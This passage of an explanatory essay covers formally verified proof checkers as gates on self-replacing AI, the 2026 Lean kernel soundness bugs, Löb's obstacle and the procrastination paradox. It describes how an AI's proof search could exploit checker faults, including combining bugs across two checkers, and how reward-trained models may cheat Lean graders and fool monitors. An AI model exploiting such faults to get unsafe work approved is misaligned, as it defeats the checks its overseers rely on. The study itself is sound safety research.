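Levels 5 and 10 were each slightly slower on this proof than the level just below, but Level 11 was 193 times faster than Level 2. Level 10 adds conditional rewriting, which replaces one expression with an equal one when certain conditions hold.

Level 11 can still prove only what Level 1 could prove with unlimited time and memory. The process never leads to a stronger theory. For example, let T be Milawa's theory, and suppose somebody proposes a checker for T plus the axiom "T is consistent". The new checker would accept a one-line proof of that axiom. If its fidelity claim were true, Level 1 would also accept some proof that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that can happen only if T is inconsistent. So if T is sound, the fidelity claim is false and has no proof in T, and Milawa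 does not switch to the new checker.

The same restriction would apply to an AI whose gate worked like Milawa. The AI could make its checker much faster, but no generation could move to a theory that proves more than the first one did. Löb's theorem shows why an AI might want a stronger theory when it has to rely on its successor's reasoning. Fidelity is also a weak requirement. Davis and Myreen note that a checker that accepted no proofs at all would be safe to install, though useless.

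Davis's original argument depended on people reading Level 1 and trusting the system that ran it. Myreen and Davis later replaced much of that trust with proof. They used HOL4 to show that Milawa's logic is sound, that its 1,700-line kernel follows the logic, and that a purpose-built system called Jitawa runs the kernel correctly. Jitawa consists of about 8,200 machine instructions for ordinary 64-bit x86 processors. The final theorem combines these results to show that the kernel, when run on Jitawa, can never accept a false statement as proved, whatever replacements its users install.

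This proof also uses a stronger theory than the one it is about. It is carried out in higher-order logic, which can prove that Milawa's simpler logic is sound. The proof relies on HOL4 being correct and on a formal model of part of the x86 instruction set. The processor remains unverified, as do about 200 lines of C and 200 lines of assembly code that start the program and handle input and output. Running through all the replacements on Jitawa took five days, about eight times as long as on a good unverified system.

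### The faults of 2026

Until recently, people mostly came across kernel bugs while doing other work or reading the code. In 2026, several people used AI to look for them, aiming to prove "False", a statement that no consistent theory can prove. In the logics that proof assistants use, every statement follows from False, so a checker that accepts one proof of it can be made to accept anything.

On 22 July, the developers of Lean (2026) fixed a soundness bug in the official kernel that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. An attacker could use it only by running malicious code in the same process as the kernel. Such code already had simpler ways to make Lean accept a bad proof, so the bug added little risk. It did not affect Comparator, the tool the developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources. Comparator examines exported proofs without loading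 the submitted code.

The next fault was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was wrong and depended on a missing check in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types.

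Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, gave the history in an account that skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers pushed a fix within an hour and released new versions. Lean's notice for that day confirms that the fault also affected people who used Comparator.

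Kumar's disproof had also passed nanoda, which made the check that the official kernel had left out but had an unrelated fault of its own. The false proof was built so that each program accepted the part the other would have rejected. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda fault, and Bailey had fixed it about a week before Gopinathan's report, but Kumar's proof still passed the older version. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

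Lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel because Carneiro had copied that part of the design, and his unfinished verification did not cover it.

More fixes followed in August. The notes for Lean's release of 10 August list 12 changes to the kernel and related checks. They describe five as fixes for soundness problems and a sixth as a fix for a possible one. Two of the five affected users of Comparator. The release of 21 August dealt with several others. According to Lean's notes, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported one of them using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then produced two different false proofs from it. The faults of late July and August differed in whether a second checker helped:

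| Fixed in Lean | General nature of the fault | Did nanoda catch it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 July | Missing check on nested data types | Only in a version without its own separate fault |
| 21 August | Stored results of earlier comparisons affected later ones | Yes |
| 21 August | Wrong answer about whether an expression was a proposition | No, it accepted the same false proof |
| 21 August | Memory error in the software that runs the kernel | Yes, it does not use that software |

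The developers also found an old copy of the faulty test for propositions elsewhere in the kernel and corrected it. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported another false proof, caused by a fault outside the kernel.

None of these faults was a failure of a verified checker, since no one had verified Lean's official kernel or nanoda, and the verification of lean4lean was incomplete. But these searches did not target Candle or Milawa, so they give no direct evidence of how well those programs would withstand a similar search. Kumar had a commercial reason to publish his false disproof, since it drew attention to a company that uses Candle.

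### Two lessons about kernel design

De Moura described the fault of 28 July as a bug in the program, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory. He concluded that checking a proof with an independent kernel still works, because the false disproof needed a different bug in each of two programs. Users would have to keep both programs up to date. Lean's developers promised more testing and more independent checkers.

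Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, responded to the same episode in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog, Machine Logic. He challenged Lean's decision to build rules for inductive types, including complicated nested ones, into its kernel. In Isabelle and the HOL systems, code outside the kernel constructs such types from simpler ideas, and the kernel checks each step. A mistake in that outside code would normally stop the construction without creating a false theorem. Paulson acknowledged that people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and said that somebody might discover a terrible new one the next day.

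The summer's faults mostly support Paulson. Several of them involved inductive types, and anyone writing a second checker is likely to have trouble with the same complicated rules. In August, both the official kernel and nanoda accepted the same false proof, which shows that separate authors can make the same mistake. Still, nanoda caught other false proofs, and Lean cannot easily change its logic because so much mathematics has already been written in it.

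The two approaches can also work together. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, wrote lean-inductive-models, a tool that translates inductive types into simpler forms. It caught both false proofs that OpenAI's agent produced from the comparison fault. If the tool covered the whole language, a verified checker for a simpler theory could examine the translated proofs. Lean's users could then keep its rich language without having to trust all the rules that come with it.

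### Searching for proofs also finds faults

Even if a proof assistant has checked millions of honest proofs without accepting a false one, that is very little evidence of how it would handle a program that searches for any proof it will accept. Honest users write ordinary definitions and try to prove statements they believe are true, so they rarely use the strange combinations of features where a fault is likely to remain.

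Suppose there is a 50% chance that a kernel contains a fault, and that if it does, each honest proof has a one-in-a-billion chance of triggering the fault. There is then a 99.9% chance that the first million honest proofs will not reveal an existing fault. A million honest proofs without trouble would therefore lower the probability that the kernel is faulty only from 50% to about 49.98%, and an AI that searches for the fault may need to trigger it only once.

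An AI could exploit a fault in the checker without being hostile or knowing that it is doing so, because its search may simply favour any proof that the checker accepts. If a proposed successor is harmful, no correct proof of its safety exists in a sound theory, so any "proof" the checker accepts depends on a fault. If the successor is safe, a correct proof may exist but be harder to find than a false one. A proof of False is especially useful because it can be reused for every successor. Even if finding one took as much computation as finding 100 correct proofs, it would take less computation overall after the hundredth successor.

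Adding a second checker reduces the risk less than it seems to, because an AI that searches for proofs does not choose them at random. Two checkers that each fail independently on one random proof in a million will both fail on about one in a trillion, but an AI that knows a fault in each can try to combine the faults in one proof, as Kumar's disproof did. A second checker helps most when it has no fault that the AI can find, and error rates on random proofs do not show how likely that is.

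*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026) is a bet between two specialists, Max and Thomas, about whether AI systems will exploit Lean in this way. AI companies have an incentive to train models on Lean problems because a computer can mark the answers. Max expects some of these models to learn to cheat, since models trained with rewards have often done so elsewhere. He says it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the bugs it reported by looking for them or whether some turned up when a model cheated during training. He fears that a model that had learned to fool both Lean and the systems monitoring it might also be good at fooling people.

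Thomas has bet $256 that no flawed AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result will appear within a year, pass Comparator, and survive at least 48 hours of discussion by experienced Lean users before anyone finds the flaw. He expects AI systems to find more faults and to cheat, but he thinks experts will notice quickly. A false proof that passes Comparator has to exist as a file of plain data, which experts can examine safely with many different tools. For example, if someone writes out the declaration behind the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code and loads it again, Lean reports an error before the declaration reaches the kernel.

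This is a good reason to expect mathematicians to be able to protect their results, but it is less reassuring for an AI that replaces itself as soon as its checker accepts a proof. Kumar published his disproof on 25 July, and Lean's developers had a fix on 28 July. If that proof had been about the safety of a successor, the successor could have been running for three days by then, and it might have been the one deciding whether to install the fix.

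## Whether a successor's own reasoning can be trusted: Löb's theorem

The old heater controller can prove that its successor never outputs more than 80 by checking every entry in the successor's table. A more capable successor would decide what to do as situations came up. If it had the same design as its parent, it would take an action only after finding a proof, in the same theory T, that the action serves the goal. The parent would then have to prove that choices not yet made will serve the goal. It can't do this inside T by arguing that the successor acts only on proofs and that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, rules out that argument even if T is sound and the checker has no bugs.

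Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle* in a draft paper announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They were studying *tiling* agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so that one design repeats across generations like a pattern of tiles. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, call the wider problem of reasoning about a successor more intelligent than oneself *Vingean reflection*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict what a greater intelligence will do. An agent that could predict a smarter successor's every move would already be as smart as that successor, so the original agent has to rely on general facts about how its successor makes decisions.

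### The missing step

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with two parts. A *suggester*, which may be very intelligent but need not be trusted, proposes an action along with a proof that the action is at least as good as a fixed fallback, such as doing nothing. A *verifier* checks the proof. The agent takes the action if the proof is correct and the fallback otherwise. Rewriting its own code counts as an action, so the agent needs the same kind of proof to do that as to move a robot arm.

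If T is sound, the agent never does worse than the fallback, because whatever it does is either the fallback or something T proves to be at least as good.

Now suppose the agent wants to use this argument for a successor of the same design. Let G(a) be the statement that action a is at least as good as the successor's fallback, and let □φ be short for "T proves φ". By examining the successor's code, the agent can prove in T that

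- (A) if the successor takes action a, then either a is its fallback or □G(a).

What it needs is

- (B) if the successor takes action a, then G(a).

The fallback is as good as itself, so only the other case matters. The agent can get from (A) to (B) if T also proves

- (C) □G(a) → G(a), for every action a.

If the successor's fallback is also at least as good as the parent's, (B) is enough to justify the rewrite. (C) looks harmless, since anyone who accepts proofs in T already believes it.

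The heater shows why T cannot supply it. Suppose the new controller outputs a number only after finding a proof in T that the number is at most 80. T proves that 95 is more than 80, so the controller could output 95 only if T also proved the opposite and was therefore inconsistent. To rule out that output by this route, the old controller would have to prove in T that T is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem forbids.

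In this case the new controller can avoid the problem by comparing its number with 80 directly, and T can prove that the comparison works. But no simple comparison will show whether a plan to build a power station is good.

### Löb's theorem and its proof

Leon Henkin had asked what one can say about sentences that assert their own provability. Löb's answer applies to PA and to any stronger theory of the usual kind:

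> If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

So T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only in cases where it proves φ anyway. The argument uses three facts about T:

- (D1) If T proves φ, then T proves □φ, because it can verify the proof step by step.
- (D2) T proves that if □(φ → χ) and □φ, then □χ.
- (D3) T proves that if □φ, then □□φ. This is D1 again, proved inside T.

Assume T proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. In words, ψ is "if T proves this sentence, then φ".

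1. T proves □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from the equivalence, D1 and D2.
2. T proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 1 and D2.
3. T proves □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
4. T proves □ψ → □φ, from lines 2 and 3.
5. T proves □ψ → φ, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. T proves ψ, because line 5 is equivalent to ψ.
7. T proves □ψ, from line 6 and D1.
8. T proves φ, from lines 5 and 7.

If φ is the statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that T is consistent, and the theorem gives Gödel's result that T proves its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1.

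For the agent, φ is G(a). If T proved (C) for every action a, it would prove G(a) for every a, so the verifier would approve every action. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, T would then prove that the successor's fallback is the worst possible policy. The builders could write (C) into the theory as an axiom, since an axiom can refer to the theory that contains it, but doing so for every statement φ would make the theory inconsistent.

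If the builders leave the axiom out, the theory stays sound, but the agent rejects successors that they can see are safe. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the same problem and also struggles to prove that any change is an improvement. It needs a proof that a rewrite is better than continuing unchanged. If its theory were inconsistent, a machine that continued unchanged might accept a false proof in favour of any action, and that action might happen to be the best one possible. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that a rewrite would do strictly better.

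Some changes avoid the obstacle. For example, an agent can prove that a faster sorting routine returns the same lists as the old one and so leaves its choices unchanged. This proof does not depend on whether those choices are good. If the rule requires only that the new version do at least as well as the old one, and faster sorting does no harm, the agent can accept the change.

### A finite stock of trust

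T cannot prove its own soundness, but a stronger theory can. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a ladder of theories built on this fact. Let T₀ be a familiar theory such as PA. Let T₁ be T₀ with an extra axiom for each statement φ: "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". Let T₂ be T₁ with the corresponding axioms about T₁. Three generations can then work as follows:

1. The first agent reasons in T₂ and designs a second that acts on proofs in T₁. It proves that the second agent takes an action a only if T₁ proves G(a). T₂ has the axiom "if T₁ proves G(a), then G(a)", so the first agent can approve the second.
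2. The second agent reasons in T₁ and designs a third that acts on proofs in T₀. T₁ has the axioms it needs about T₀, so it approves the third.
3. The third agent reasons in T₀. It can still prove that its own actions are good and carry them out. But T₀ has no axiom that vouches for T₀, so it cannot approve a fourth agent that acts on proofs in T₀.

The first agent can also prove that the third will act well, because the second agent starts a successor only if T₁ proves that the successor will act well, and the axioms of T₂ imply that whatever T₁ proves is true.

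An agent that begins with T₇ can rewrite itself only seven times, which Fallenstein and Soares do not find particularly satisfactory. But builders who know roughly how many rewrites they want can start with a high enough theory, even T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀,₀₀₀. A short program can list that theory's axioms, and if PA is sound, every axiom added to PA to build it is true. Logicians can also extend the sequence of theories past all the finite numbers. An agent that starts there can decide later how many times to rewrite itself, though the number will still be finite.

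A worse defect is that each generation has a weaker theory than its parent, even though later generations are supposed to be more capable. Milawa's levels avoid this because they all prove the same theorems, but Milawa never has to prove that those theorems are true.

### Leaving the last step to the builders

That suggests a simple reply to the whole problem. The parent could settle for proving that its successor acts only on checked proofs. Let J(X) be the statement that

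1. X takes an action a, other than its fallback or starting a successor, only if K has accepted a proof in T of G(a); and
2. X starts a successor Y only if K has accepted a proof in T of J(Y).

J is the earlier invariant I with a weaker first part. I(X) requires X's actions to meet the goal, whereas J(X) requires only that X have proofs that they do. T can prove J(Y) from Y's code, just as it can prove that a program never prints an answer before running a certain test. The proof doesn't assume that T is sound, so Löb's theorem doesn't block it, and every generation builds the gate into the next. As in the induction over generations, the builders take the last step outside T. They assume that T is sound and conclude that every action with an accepted proof meets the goal.

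This reply works for the narrow question of whether the proof checker stays in place. The Löbian obstacle therefore limits what an AI can justify to itself without weakening the builders' guarantee.

J lets the AI replace itself, but the limit still prevents it from making plans that rely on its replacements. This can matter a great deal, because G(a) often depends on what later generations will do. Suppose an AI is considering whether to build a nuclear reactor that its successors will operate. To show that the reactor will never melt down, the AI has to show that its successors will operate it safely. It can prove that, before moving a control rod, they will prove in T that the movement is safe. But it cannot conclude from this that the movements will be safe, so it has no proof that the reactor is a good idea.

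The rule also has to define in advance what counts as starting a successor. If the agent built a separate machine that the rule did not classify as a successor, the second clause would not apply. Fallenstein and Soares want an agent to treat its future versions as an ordinary part of the world and to judge creating them by the effects, as it would any other action. Such an agent could consider moving to a very different design, perhaps one spread over many computers with no single part in charge, whereas an agent bound by J can't approve a successor that works on any other principle, however good.

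A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* similarly wanted an agent to seek information because it expects to decide better as a result. An agent that simply assumes "information is good" will also seek information in ordinary cases, but it can't notice when doing so stops improving its decisions. In the thread under *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, Paul Christiano, who worked with MIRI on these problems, said that no formal framework yet captured reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality".

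### Steinhardt's counter-proposal

In the same thread, Steinhardt objected that an AI can do without such reasoning by picking successors whose code is easy to verify. His example was a C program whose function chooseAction picks each action. Before replacing that function with chooseAction2, the AI might require a proof that, after some finite time, the new function always produces higher utility than the old one would have. Steinhardt thought it was probably impossible to decide this for every pair of functions, but easy for suitable choices of chooseAction2.

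One method divides the possible states of the world into a finite number of pieces and draws an arrow from one piece to another if any state in the first can lead to any state in the second. For a heater, the pieces might be "too cold", "comfortable", "warm" and "dangerously hot". If no path of arrows leads from "comfortable" to "dangerously hot", a comfortable house will never become dangerously hot. Because the diagram is finite, a program can check all of it. The arrows may include transitions that never happen, so the method can reject a safe controller, but it will not accept a dangerous one if the arrows cover everything that can happen. Steinhardt acknowledged that the method is fairly weak, but noted that such techniques have worked very well on quite complex systems.

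He also suggested a more general rule, that every modification must come with a proof of its safety. He expected such a proof to require analyzing the code itself. He did not expect an AI to succeed by arguing that its new version is safe because that version will do only what it proves to be safe.

Fallenstein answered that MIRI had started with this same rule, and that the Löbian obstacle is unrelated to the impossibility of deciding every case. Steinhardt was also relying on the argument he rejected, since he expected an AI with his rule to be safe because it would only make changes it had proved safe. She asked why the AI should not be able to reason the same way about the program it was about to build.

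Steinhardt and Fallenstein were each right about a different sort of successor. If the parent can analyse how the successor will behave, as with the heater, it never needs to mention what the successor can prove, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. If the successor will invent plans that the parent could not have thought of, the parent has no diagram of its behaviour to work from. Steinhardt asked for a concrete system that runs into the obstacle, but Fallenstein could offer only toy models, because nobody knew how to write down a real self-improving AI.

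### Theories that never run out

An agent could keep making successors that reason by proof if there were an infinite series of theories, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each proving the soundness of the next. The index now rises from parent to child, so the series never runs out. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found such a series, but Fallenstein notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that its theories are unsound, though consistent.

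Her note describes a better series, which she worked out with Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. It asks less of each theory, namely a proof that the next one is consistent. The construction uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and the fact that every formal proof has a code number. Let ψ(n) be the statement that n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Then Tₙ is PA plus the single axiom

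ψ(n) → "Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

For example, PA can decode the number 5 and verify that it is not a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. So T₅ proves ψ(5), and from its extra axiom it proves that T₆ is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, the same argument works for every other number. But PA cannot prove the single statement that ψ(n) holds for all n, because that would be a proof that ZFC is consistent.

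It remains to show that the theories themselves are consistent:

1. Suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let N be the smallest code of a proof of a contradiction. Then ψ(N) is false, and PA can prove that it is false, so the extra axiom of T_N adds nothing and T_N is equivalent to PA. The theory before it is equivalent to PA plus "PA is consistent", and so on back to T₀, which sits N steps up a finite ladder. ZFC proves that every theory on this ladder is consistent.
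2. The reasoning in step 1 can take place inside ZFC. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent. Equivalently, it proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent.
3. Suppose that T₀ really were inconsistent. ZFC could check the contradiction and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, this happens only if ZFC is inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too.
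4. If any later theory Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove that fact as well as its opposite. Then Tₙ would be inconsistent, and so would every theory back to T₀.

The theories are also sound, because each adds a true axiom to PA. In effect, the series is another stock of trust. It is finite only if ZFC contains a contradiction, and its size is then the code of the first contradiction.

A proof of consistency is enough for goals of the form "this never happens". Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves that a successor will never destroy the world, but the successor does destroy it at some step t. If the world follows computable rules, a program could simulate it up to step t, so PA can prove that the disaster happens, and therefore Tₙ₊₁ can too. Tₙ₊₁ would then be inconsistent, because it would prove both that the disaster happens and that it never does. Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, Tₙ also proves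 that any "never" statement Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. For goals of this kind, an agent that reasons in Tₙ can therefore approve a successor that acts on proofs in Tₙ₊₁.

Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to an agent that adds up utility over time, provided it gives later periods less weight so that the total stays finite. The agent tries to prove that action a earns at least as much as the fallback in the long run. If this is false, then at some finite time the fallback has already earned more than action a could earn in total, even if action a received the maximum from some point onwards. A computer could find those times and verify the shortfall. "Action a earns at least as much" is therefore equivalent to "no such shortfall ever appears", and an agent using the series can rely on its successors' proofs of it.

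The theories become weaker along the series. Each proves everything the next one proves, and also proves that the next one is consistent, which the next one can't prove about itself. But Fallenstein shows that from some point on they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength, so later agents do not keep getting weaker by that measure.

### How far such a series can go

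Logicians had already studied series like this. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay with the theorem that a program can list an infinite series of sound theories, each of which proves the next consistent. They also note that no program can list such a series of consistent theories in a way that lets PA prove the general statement that every theory in it proves the next consistent. An agent can therefore confirm this for each theory as it reaches it, but cannot prove it in PA beforehand for the whole series.

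There are properties between consistency and full soundness. A theory is *1-consistent* if adding any true "never" statement to it produces no contradiction. It is *2-consistent* if the same holds for true statements of the more complicated form "for every x there is a y such that ...", where a program can check any given x and y. Each property guarantees that more of what the theory proves is true. Combining the results that Łełyk and Walsh prove or report gives the following picture:

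| What each theory proves about the next | A claim that is then true if the next theory proves it | Can a program list an infinite series of theories that have the property? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is consistent | "The temperature never exceeds 80" | Yes |
| It is 1-consistent | "Every request eventually gets an answer" | Yes |
| It is 2-consistent | "From some day on, the new version always does better" | No |
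| It is sound | Any claim in the language of arithmetic | No |

If a program can compute the utilities, the third row covers Steinhardt's condition for replacing chooseAction. An agent may well be able to prove the condition for one successor whose code it understands. But in an endless line of generations whose theories are all 2-consistent, the agents cannot all have a general proof that their immediate successor's conclusions of this kind are true.

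The barrier in the last row disappears if the theories don't have to be 2-consistent. Łełyk and Walsh present a construction by Albert Visser in which each theory proves every instance of soundness for the next. All the theories are consistent, but they are not 1-consistent, so each proves that some program will stop when it actually runs forever. Łełyk and Walsh also show that some infinite series of 2-consistent theories exist if no program has to list them. This doesn't help an AI, because it has to work out which theory its successor will use.

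### Polymorphism and memory

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed *parametric polymorphism*, which lets every generation use the same theory. The theory includes a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. Roughly, its extra axiom is that if the theory proves something about κ, and κ is greater than 0, then the same thing is true of κ − 1. A parent can use this to rely on its child's proofs if κ is greater than 0, on its grandchild's if κ is greater than 1, and so on. The axiom is true for any value of κ, but each value allows only finitely many generations, so leaving κ unspecified doesn't remove the limit.

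*Model polymorphism* applies a related idea to universes of sets in which the axioms hold. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented it in HOL4. The self-trust they started from is compatible with Löb's theorem because the copy of HOL described inside the system does not include their assumption that a very large infinity exists. A stronger theory is therefore used to show that a weaker one can be trusted. To repeat the step for later generations, they assume an infinite hierarchy of such infinities. In an exchange about outside reviews of MIRI's papers, one reviewer said that self-updating programs motivated this work but that the paper did not explore any concretely.

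*Vingean Reflection*, a post on open problems in the field, reports that two approaches avoid the Löbian obstacle without falling into the procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off its task for ever. They are model polymorphism and the "consistency waterfall", a modified form of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's infinite series. Researchers still did not regard either as a final solution, although according to the post they had not explained why very clearly.

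An agent's trust in its own past raises the same problem as its trust in its successors. Suppose an AI finds a note in its memory that it proved φ last year. Inside T, it cannot conclude that φ is true just because T proves φ. It can keep the whole proof and check it again, which is safe but may take a lot of computation, and it would have to store every proof that it might want to use later.

Another approach is to let all the agents use PA and look for particular cases in which Löb's theorem helps them, since they only have to prove □φ → φ to prove φ. *A simple model of the loebstacle* describes a game in which each agent in a long line can continue, quit or explode, and sensible agents would continue indefinitely. Each agent searches for proofs that an action earns at least a certain amount, starting with the highest amount. The first result is a failure of self-trust. The failure depends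 on which amounts an agent considers and which amount its successor considers first. A safety argument that depends on search order would be hard to maintain through a billion rewrites.

### Changing the logic

Löb's theorem holds for any notion of proof, knowledge or belief that satisfies D1, D2 and D3 and can express self-referential sentences. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) shows that these conditions are met by most of the popular logics that philosophers and computer scientists use to model what an agent knows or believes. The standard logic of knowledge has an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent then knows everything, including falsehoods. In the standard logic of belief, an axiom that the agent's beliefs are consistent implies that it believes a contradiction.

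Ahrenbach wants to allow self-reference, because people reason about self-referential sentences and advanced AI systems will too. He proposes two logics that avoid the obstacle by relaxing axioms. These logics may better model how a reasonable agent thinks about its knowledge, but they are little help with a gate. A logic of belief can do without D1, D2 and D3, but they are facts about proofs in PA, so the builders can't relax them without changing the theory. Logicians have constructed arithmetics that prove their own consistency, but these either lack basic axioms about how numbers grow or use a restricted form of proof.

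Nik Weaver, a mathematician, suggested in 2013 that an agent should act when it is *assertible* that an action will achieve the goal. His systems can affirm their own soundness in terms of assertibility, which Löb's theorem does not forbid, but they cannot in general infer that φ is true from "φ is assertible". A parent using such a system could show it is assertible that its successor's actions would be good, but could not in general show that they would be good, which was its original aim.

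### Agents that reason with probabilities

Every method so far assumes that the agent proves things about its environment, but a real AI would have to judge much of the world by probabilities. Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed in 2013 that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities with arbitrarily small error, though not with perfect accuracy. Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox affects this system in almost the same form as it affects the proof-based systems.

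Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. In the long run it learns to rely on its own later estimates. If it computes that it will give a statement a probability of 90% next year, it gives roughly 90% now. However, the theorems describe what happens in the limit and give no practical bound on how long that takes. Each judgement also keeps some uncertainty, which is a problem for an AI that has to approve a billion rewrites.

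Probabilities also weaken the division of labour between suggester and verifier. In a comment on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky pointed out that logic, unlike probabilistic reasoning, is monotonic, which means that a correct proof stays correct whatever else the agent learns. A verifier can therefore accept a proof from an untrusted suggester. Accurate evidence for an action can still mislead, because further evidence may outweigh it. If the same suggester offers ten true facts in favour of a rewrite, the verifier also has to consider which facts the suggester left out. The tiling paper did not even partially solve this problem, and it left open how agents with limited computing power should decide which rewrites are good enough.

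Abram Demski, a long-time contributor to MIRI's research, returned to tiling in 2024 with a broader version of the question. He says a set of properties tiles if agents that have them, and know that their successors would too, will not choose modifications that remove them. The central task is to find conditions under which one intelligence can trust another, such as an AI and its successor or a person and an AI. As of 2026, no one has a general criterion that a probabilistic agent could use in place of the gate, but an AI that only has to keep the gate in place can already do so with an ordinary proof about its successor's code.

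## A provably safe successor that never decides

An AI can keep its proof checker in place through every replacement and still achieve nothing. Nesov raised this objection in 2010, when cousin_it claimed that a proof checker and perfect knowledge of physics were enough. The AI, he wrote, might fill the future with "problem-solving machinery of no terminal value that never actually decides". Something has terminal value if it is worth having for its own sake, and this machinery would exist only to work out a decision that never comes. Nesov warned that the AI would kill everyone in the process. It might reach a good decision afterwards, but too late for the people it had killed. He called it the "Friendly AI of Doom", because such an AI visibly works to keep its Friendliness provable, without regard for people.

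Nesov gave no mechanism, but one is easy to supply. An AI that is unsure what its goal requires could decide better with more computing power, so it designs a larger successor and proves that the successor keeps the goal. The successor is in the same position and does the same. The proof checker accepts every replacement, and the computers gradually take over the land and energy that people need.

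### Failing to act and doing harm

The objection combines a failure to achieve the goal with harm done during the preparations. An AI can be guilty of either without the other, so the builders need two requirements:

| What the AI does | "It eventually makes a good decision" | "It never kills anyone" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sits idle for ever | Violated | Met |
| Expands, kills people, then decides well | Met | Violated |
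| Expands, kills people and never decides | Violated | Violated |
| Prepares harmlessly, then decides well | Met | Met |

The harm could get past the gate because the invariant in the induction over generations required everything a program does, "apart from starting a successor", to meet the goal G. This exemption seems harmless when the successor is a new file on the same computer, but if the successor is a vast new computer built on farmland, it may cover the most destructive thing the AI ever does. The builders can close this gap by applying "it never kills anyone" to every action, including building successors, but that wouldn't make the AI act.

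### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists distinguish *safety* properties, which require that something bad never happens, from *liveness* properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Leslie Lamport drew this distinction in 1977 while studying programs that run at the same time and share data. At a crossroads, "the lights are never green in both directions" is a safety property and "every waiting car eventually gets a green light" is a liveness property. Lights that stay red in all directions satisfy the safety property but not the liveness property.

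Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made the distinction precise in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treated a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of runs.

- A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Once both lights have been green, nothing that happens later can undo it.
- A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. However long a car has waited, the light could still turn green.

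They also proved that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the house reaches 20 degrees without ever passing 30" combines a safety property (the house never passes 30 degrees) with a liveness property (it eventually reaches 20).

A safety property that allows a successor to idle for any finite number of steps, however large, therefore also allows it to idle forever. If idling forever violated the property, then by definition the violation would occur within some finite number of steps, k, and no later action could repair it. The property would then forbid idling for k steps, which contradicts the assumption.

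A gate that requires only safety will admit a successor that does nothing, unless the requirement forbids idling past some definite time. The proof is short because the successor's code can be a single loop. The idle successor never starts a successor of its own, so it also meets the part of the invariant about later generations. Comparing successors with a fallback doesn't help if the fallback is to do nothing, since the idle successor is exactly as good. An AI that searches for designs with easy proofs might find this one early.

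The specification can rule this out with a liveness property, such as a requirement that the house eventually be warm. If the theory T is sound and the checker accepts a proof of that property, the house will eventually be warm. But if a successor plans to leave the heating to its own successor, the proof depends on whether the first can rely on what the second proves.

### The button

Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent whose only goal is that somebody press a certain button, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step with its code unchanged.

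The agent at each step can be treated as a separate agent, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let B(n) be the statement that agent n or a later one presses the button. Agent n follows a simple rule. If it finds a proof in T of B(n + 1), it waits, and otherwise it presses. It can reason as follows:

1. Agent n + 1 will either press the button or find a proof in T of B(n + 2), because its code says so.
2. If it presses, B(n + 1) is true.
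3. If it finds a proof, B(n + 2) is true, because whatever T proves is true. Then B(n + 1) is true as well.
4. So B(n + 1) is true in either case, and agent n can wait.

Agent n + 1 reasons the same way about agent n + 2, and so on. The checker accepts every proof, but every agent waits, so none ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*.

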